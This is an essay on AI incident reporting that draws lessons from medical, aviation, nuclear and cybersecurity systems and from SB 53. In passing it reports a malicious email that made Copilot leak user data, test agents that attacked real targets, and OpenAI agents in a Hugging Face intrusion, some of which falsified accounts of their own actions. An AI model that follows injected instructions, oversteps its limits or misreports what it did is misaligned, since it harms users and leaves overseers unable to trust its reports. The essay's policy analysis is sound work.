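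Medical reporting systems miss most harm to patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital, partly because staff didn't realise that some events were reportable.

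Such gaps make incident counts nearly useless as measures of risk. 100 reports represent about 560 cases if 82% of reactions go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do. A rise in reports could mean that a drug has become more dangerous, or only that news coverage has prompted doctors to report more reactions. Year-to-year comparisons of AI incidents have the same problem, and there are no studies to show how many incidents are missing.

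Even so, a few reports can be enough to raise an alarm. In 1999 US health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after about 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it that autumn. Follow-up studies confirmed the link, so the case is good evidence that reporting can prevent harm. Reporting worked partly because the injury was distinctive and doctors knew where to send a report.

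In March 2025, people emailed Sam Altman about their revelations from ChatGPT. They were in effect reporting an adverse reaction, but nobody had set up a system to count similar cases or compare them across chatbots. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose such a system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, because many risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release.

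Fear of lawsuits also affects whether physicians report incidents. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. A 2005 federal law gives hospitals some of this protection when they send reports to approved patient safety organisations, which analyse them and return advice.

### Cybersecurity: deadlines for fixing flaws

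Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, agree on a period to fix it, and publish the details afterwards. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and makers work together, normally allows 45. Most published flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue, so anyone running the software can check whether they are exposed.

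The deadline gives the maker a strong reason to act, because a company that ignores the warning knows roughly when its customers will read about the flaw. Researchers also have some protection, since many companies promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules, and the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against prosecuting good-faith security research.

Coordinated disclosure already works for some AI flaws. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal a user's confidential data. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the public notices left out the information needed to determine why the assistant had followed the email's instructions. Other companies could learn of the flaw from the notices, but not whether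 their own assistants shared its cause.

The custom also suits AI less well because a model's bad behaviour may appear only some of the time and be hard to train away, whereas a programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that developers can fix safety failures as easily as security flaws. A 90-day deadline could pass before anyone has a reliable fix, and publishing the flaw would then help bad actors more than users.

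#### Reporting attacks on critical infrastructure

The United States has been moving from voluntary standards to legal duties for reporting attacks that have already happened, as *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes. The broadest attempt, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, provides for companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report substantial attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24.

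Those duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it, and then set a target of May 2026. Part of the difficulty is that companies already report to many agencies. By 2023, the government had counted at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

The Act's protections are worth copying whatever happens to the rule. Plaintiffs can't obtain a report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and regulators can't base a penalty on information they got only from the report. Plaintiffs and regulators can still prove the facts from the company's other records. SB 53's reporting section offers no comparable protection in court.

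Mandatory reporting in cybersecurity also has the best statistical support of any system discussed here. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, studied state laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general, and found that they reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Comparing states with different rules gives stronger evidence than following one national trend, although complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. The loophole is also a warning for AI laws, because it shows companies interpreting a narrow definition in whatever way lets them report least.

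The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, briefly gave cybersecurity something like an NTSB. It published reviews of major attacks, including one that sharply criticised Microsoft, but it could not compel testimony. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were reviewing a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks.

### The seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied nine industries and broke reporting systems down into seven design choices. This comparison applies their framework to one system from each industry and to California's law.

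| Design choice | Aviation: ASRS | Nuclear power: INPO | Medicine: FDA device reports | Cybersecurity: the 2022 Act | Frontier AI: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with pressure from ratings | Accountability | Early warning | Accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Plant operators, to their own institute | Manufacturers and hospitals, mainly to the regulator | Infrastructure companies, to CISA | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
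| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Hazards, near misses and harm | Harm, and malfunctions that could cause it | Substantial attacks | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary in law, backed by an insurer | Mandatory for companies | Mandatory once the rule takes effect | Mandatory for developers |
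| Reporter's identity | Removed | Known to the institute | Company public, patient private | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Alerts and published lessons | Peer review and shared lessons | Inspection, warning or recall | Warnings to other companies | Official review and a yearly summary |

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. A regulator needs names and legal penalties to punish bad conduct, but an agency that wants candid accounts of near misses has to give up both. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both jobs, and suggested building separate ones. Aviation does this, with ASRS for near misses, the NTSB for accidents and the FAA for penalties.

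SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as a learning system does, and makes reporting a legal duty, as an accountability system does. But it covers too few events to support learning and gives officials too little power to enforce accountability. AI still needs an equivalent of aviation's ASRS, a protected channel for reporting near misses.

Shrishak (2023) already proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI that would be voluntary and confidential, use a simple form and give reporters limited immunity from fines. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote that proposal in a collection of sources on incident reporting, along with a survey from the same year. Of the survey's 51 respondents, 96% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another, but putting that principle into practice has been harder than agreeing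 on it.

The operator of an AI incident reporting system should neither regulate developers nor depend on them for access. According to Wei and Heim, agencies without regulatory duties are sometimes better at collecting reports because a regulator may not want reports that make it look bad. The FAA managers who reportedly discouraged filing are an example.

### Where AI differs

People notice when an aircraft crashes, and almost everyone involved works in aviation. A single AI model can give a patient bad advice, reject a job applicant and help a thief on the same afternoon. The patient might tell a doctor and the thief's victim might call the police, but the applicant tells nobody because the rejection looks ordinary. Perhaps none of them knows which model was involved.

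Pesticides may therefore be a better comparison for AI than aeroplanes. Like AI systems, they pass through many hands and harm people far from the manufacturer. US reports of pesticide incidents come from farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies. Wei and Heim describe how local offices pass information up to national ones. The arrangement is untidy, but it collects reports where people already go for help.

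That would matter for AI because few consumers think of contacting the government. In a European Commission poll cited by the same paper, 81% of people who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. Most complaints about AI would similarly go to the company that runs the app, which may have bought its model from another company. Sidhu and colleagues add that cloud providers and business partners can each hold part of the evidence. Unless these companies have to pass complaints on, the developer may not see a pattern.

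A single office for receiving AI incident reports could help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes calls about oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right agency. An AI office could similarly send a medical case to the FDA and a hiring case to a civil rights agency. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators could act on many reports without new powers over AI.

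AI products also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner model stays in service for decades, so a lesson about its rudder remains useful. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o within five days. A developer may replace a model several times before investigators finish a year-long inquiry. A model can also gain abilities without retraining. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that connecting a modest model to tools and memory can turn it into a powerful agent.

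This weakens lessons about a particular model more than lessons about an organisation. Advice to check that a test environment is really offline, or a rule about who may restart a test, would have been as useful in January 2026 as in July. AI investigators should probably spend less time on why one version misbehaved and more on why the people around it didn't notice or didn't stop it.

Bad actors also make incident reports harder to share. An aviation report about an ambiguous clearance helps every pilot and endangers nobody, but a detailed account of how a customer got an AI system's help with a weapon could teach the next customer to do the same. Cybersecurity teams have faced this problem and usually restrict details until there is a fix. An AI reporting system would need to publish reports of ordinary faults openly and share methods of misuse only through a closed channel.

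Unlike airlines, AI developers have almost no unions. Airline unions helped run several of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and a pilot who fears retaliation can turn to a union. AI developers also guard information about their models closely, so a company may resist sharing details that another would need to check its own systems.

Most importantly, no organization has the permanent job of investigating AI incidents. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face intrusion only on OpenAI's terms, whereas the NTSB chose its own questions about the Washington collision and spent a year on them. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, drawing on mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The agency would need a legal right of access to staff and records, because otherwise it could investigate only companies that agreed to it.

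### The records an investigator would need

The recording from the helicopter changed investigators' understanding of the Washington collision. Ezell and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for an AI agent. They divide the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training and standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools) and what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice badly. They use the term to sort observable failures and don't assume that agents think as people do.

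The three kinds of cause can form a chain. In Anthropic's test incidents, the unintended internet connection was a contextual factor. The models' failure to accept that their targets were real was an error of understanding, and something in their training may have made that error more likely. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an investigator who sees only the models' error might retrain the models without closing the internet connection.

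Finding the whole chain takes three groups of records.

| Records | What they include | What they could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside information the agent read, written reasoning, actions and times | Whether the agent knew that a target was real |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, training methods, change logs and a way to run the same model again | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
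| Tool information | Available tools, permissions, how the agent got access, and errors | Whether somebody gave the agent a password or it found one |

Ezell and colleagues would not put all of this in the first report. Logs can contain private conversations and trade secrets, so a report could include redacted extracts while the developer keeps the full record for investigators who request it. This fits the two-stage reporting that many laws already allow.

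The developer must still have the records when somebody asks for them. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic by default kept users' messages and models' responses for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. Short retention protects privacy, and most conversations never need investigating. But Anthropic discovered its January 2026 intrusion in August, from test records it had kept. If the same thing had happened in a customer's account with a 30-day limit and no alert, the evidence would have been gone by the end of February.

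Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would be worse, for instance when an agent can spend money or handles information about weapons. That is a sensible compromise. Requiring it by law would also help, because companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately record less, as Wei and Heim warn from experience with cyberattacks.

Even complete logs of an AI agent's activity can mislead investigators. A cockpit recorder captures what the crew says whether or not they want it to, and they can't edit the recording. But an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified accounts of their own actions. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of groups of agents may not preserve enough to trace which agent did what. Investigators therefore also need independent evidence, such as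 network traffic and the victim's logs.

Investigators may also need to rerun the model under the same conditions. OpenAI moved the models from the Hugging Face intrusion into encrypted storage, which keeps that possible. Deleting them would have destroyed the best evidence, even if it would have looked more decisive.

Some harm won't appear in the developer's records because it happens after the agent has finished. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests letting agents file incident reports themselves, with filters to keep out spurious ones. An agent that encounters another agent's message board could then alert a person. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, but people won't learn of a refusal in time if it is only written in a log that nobody is reading.
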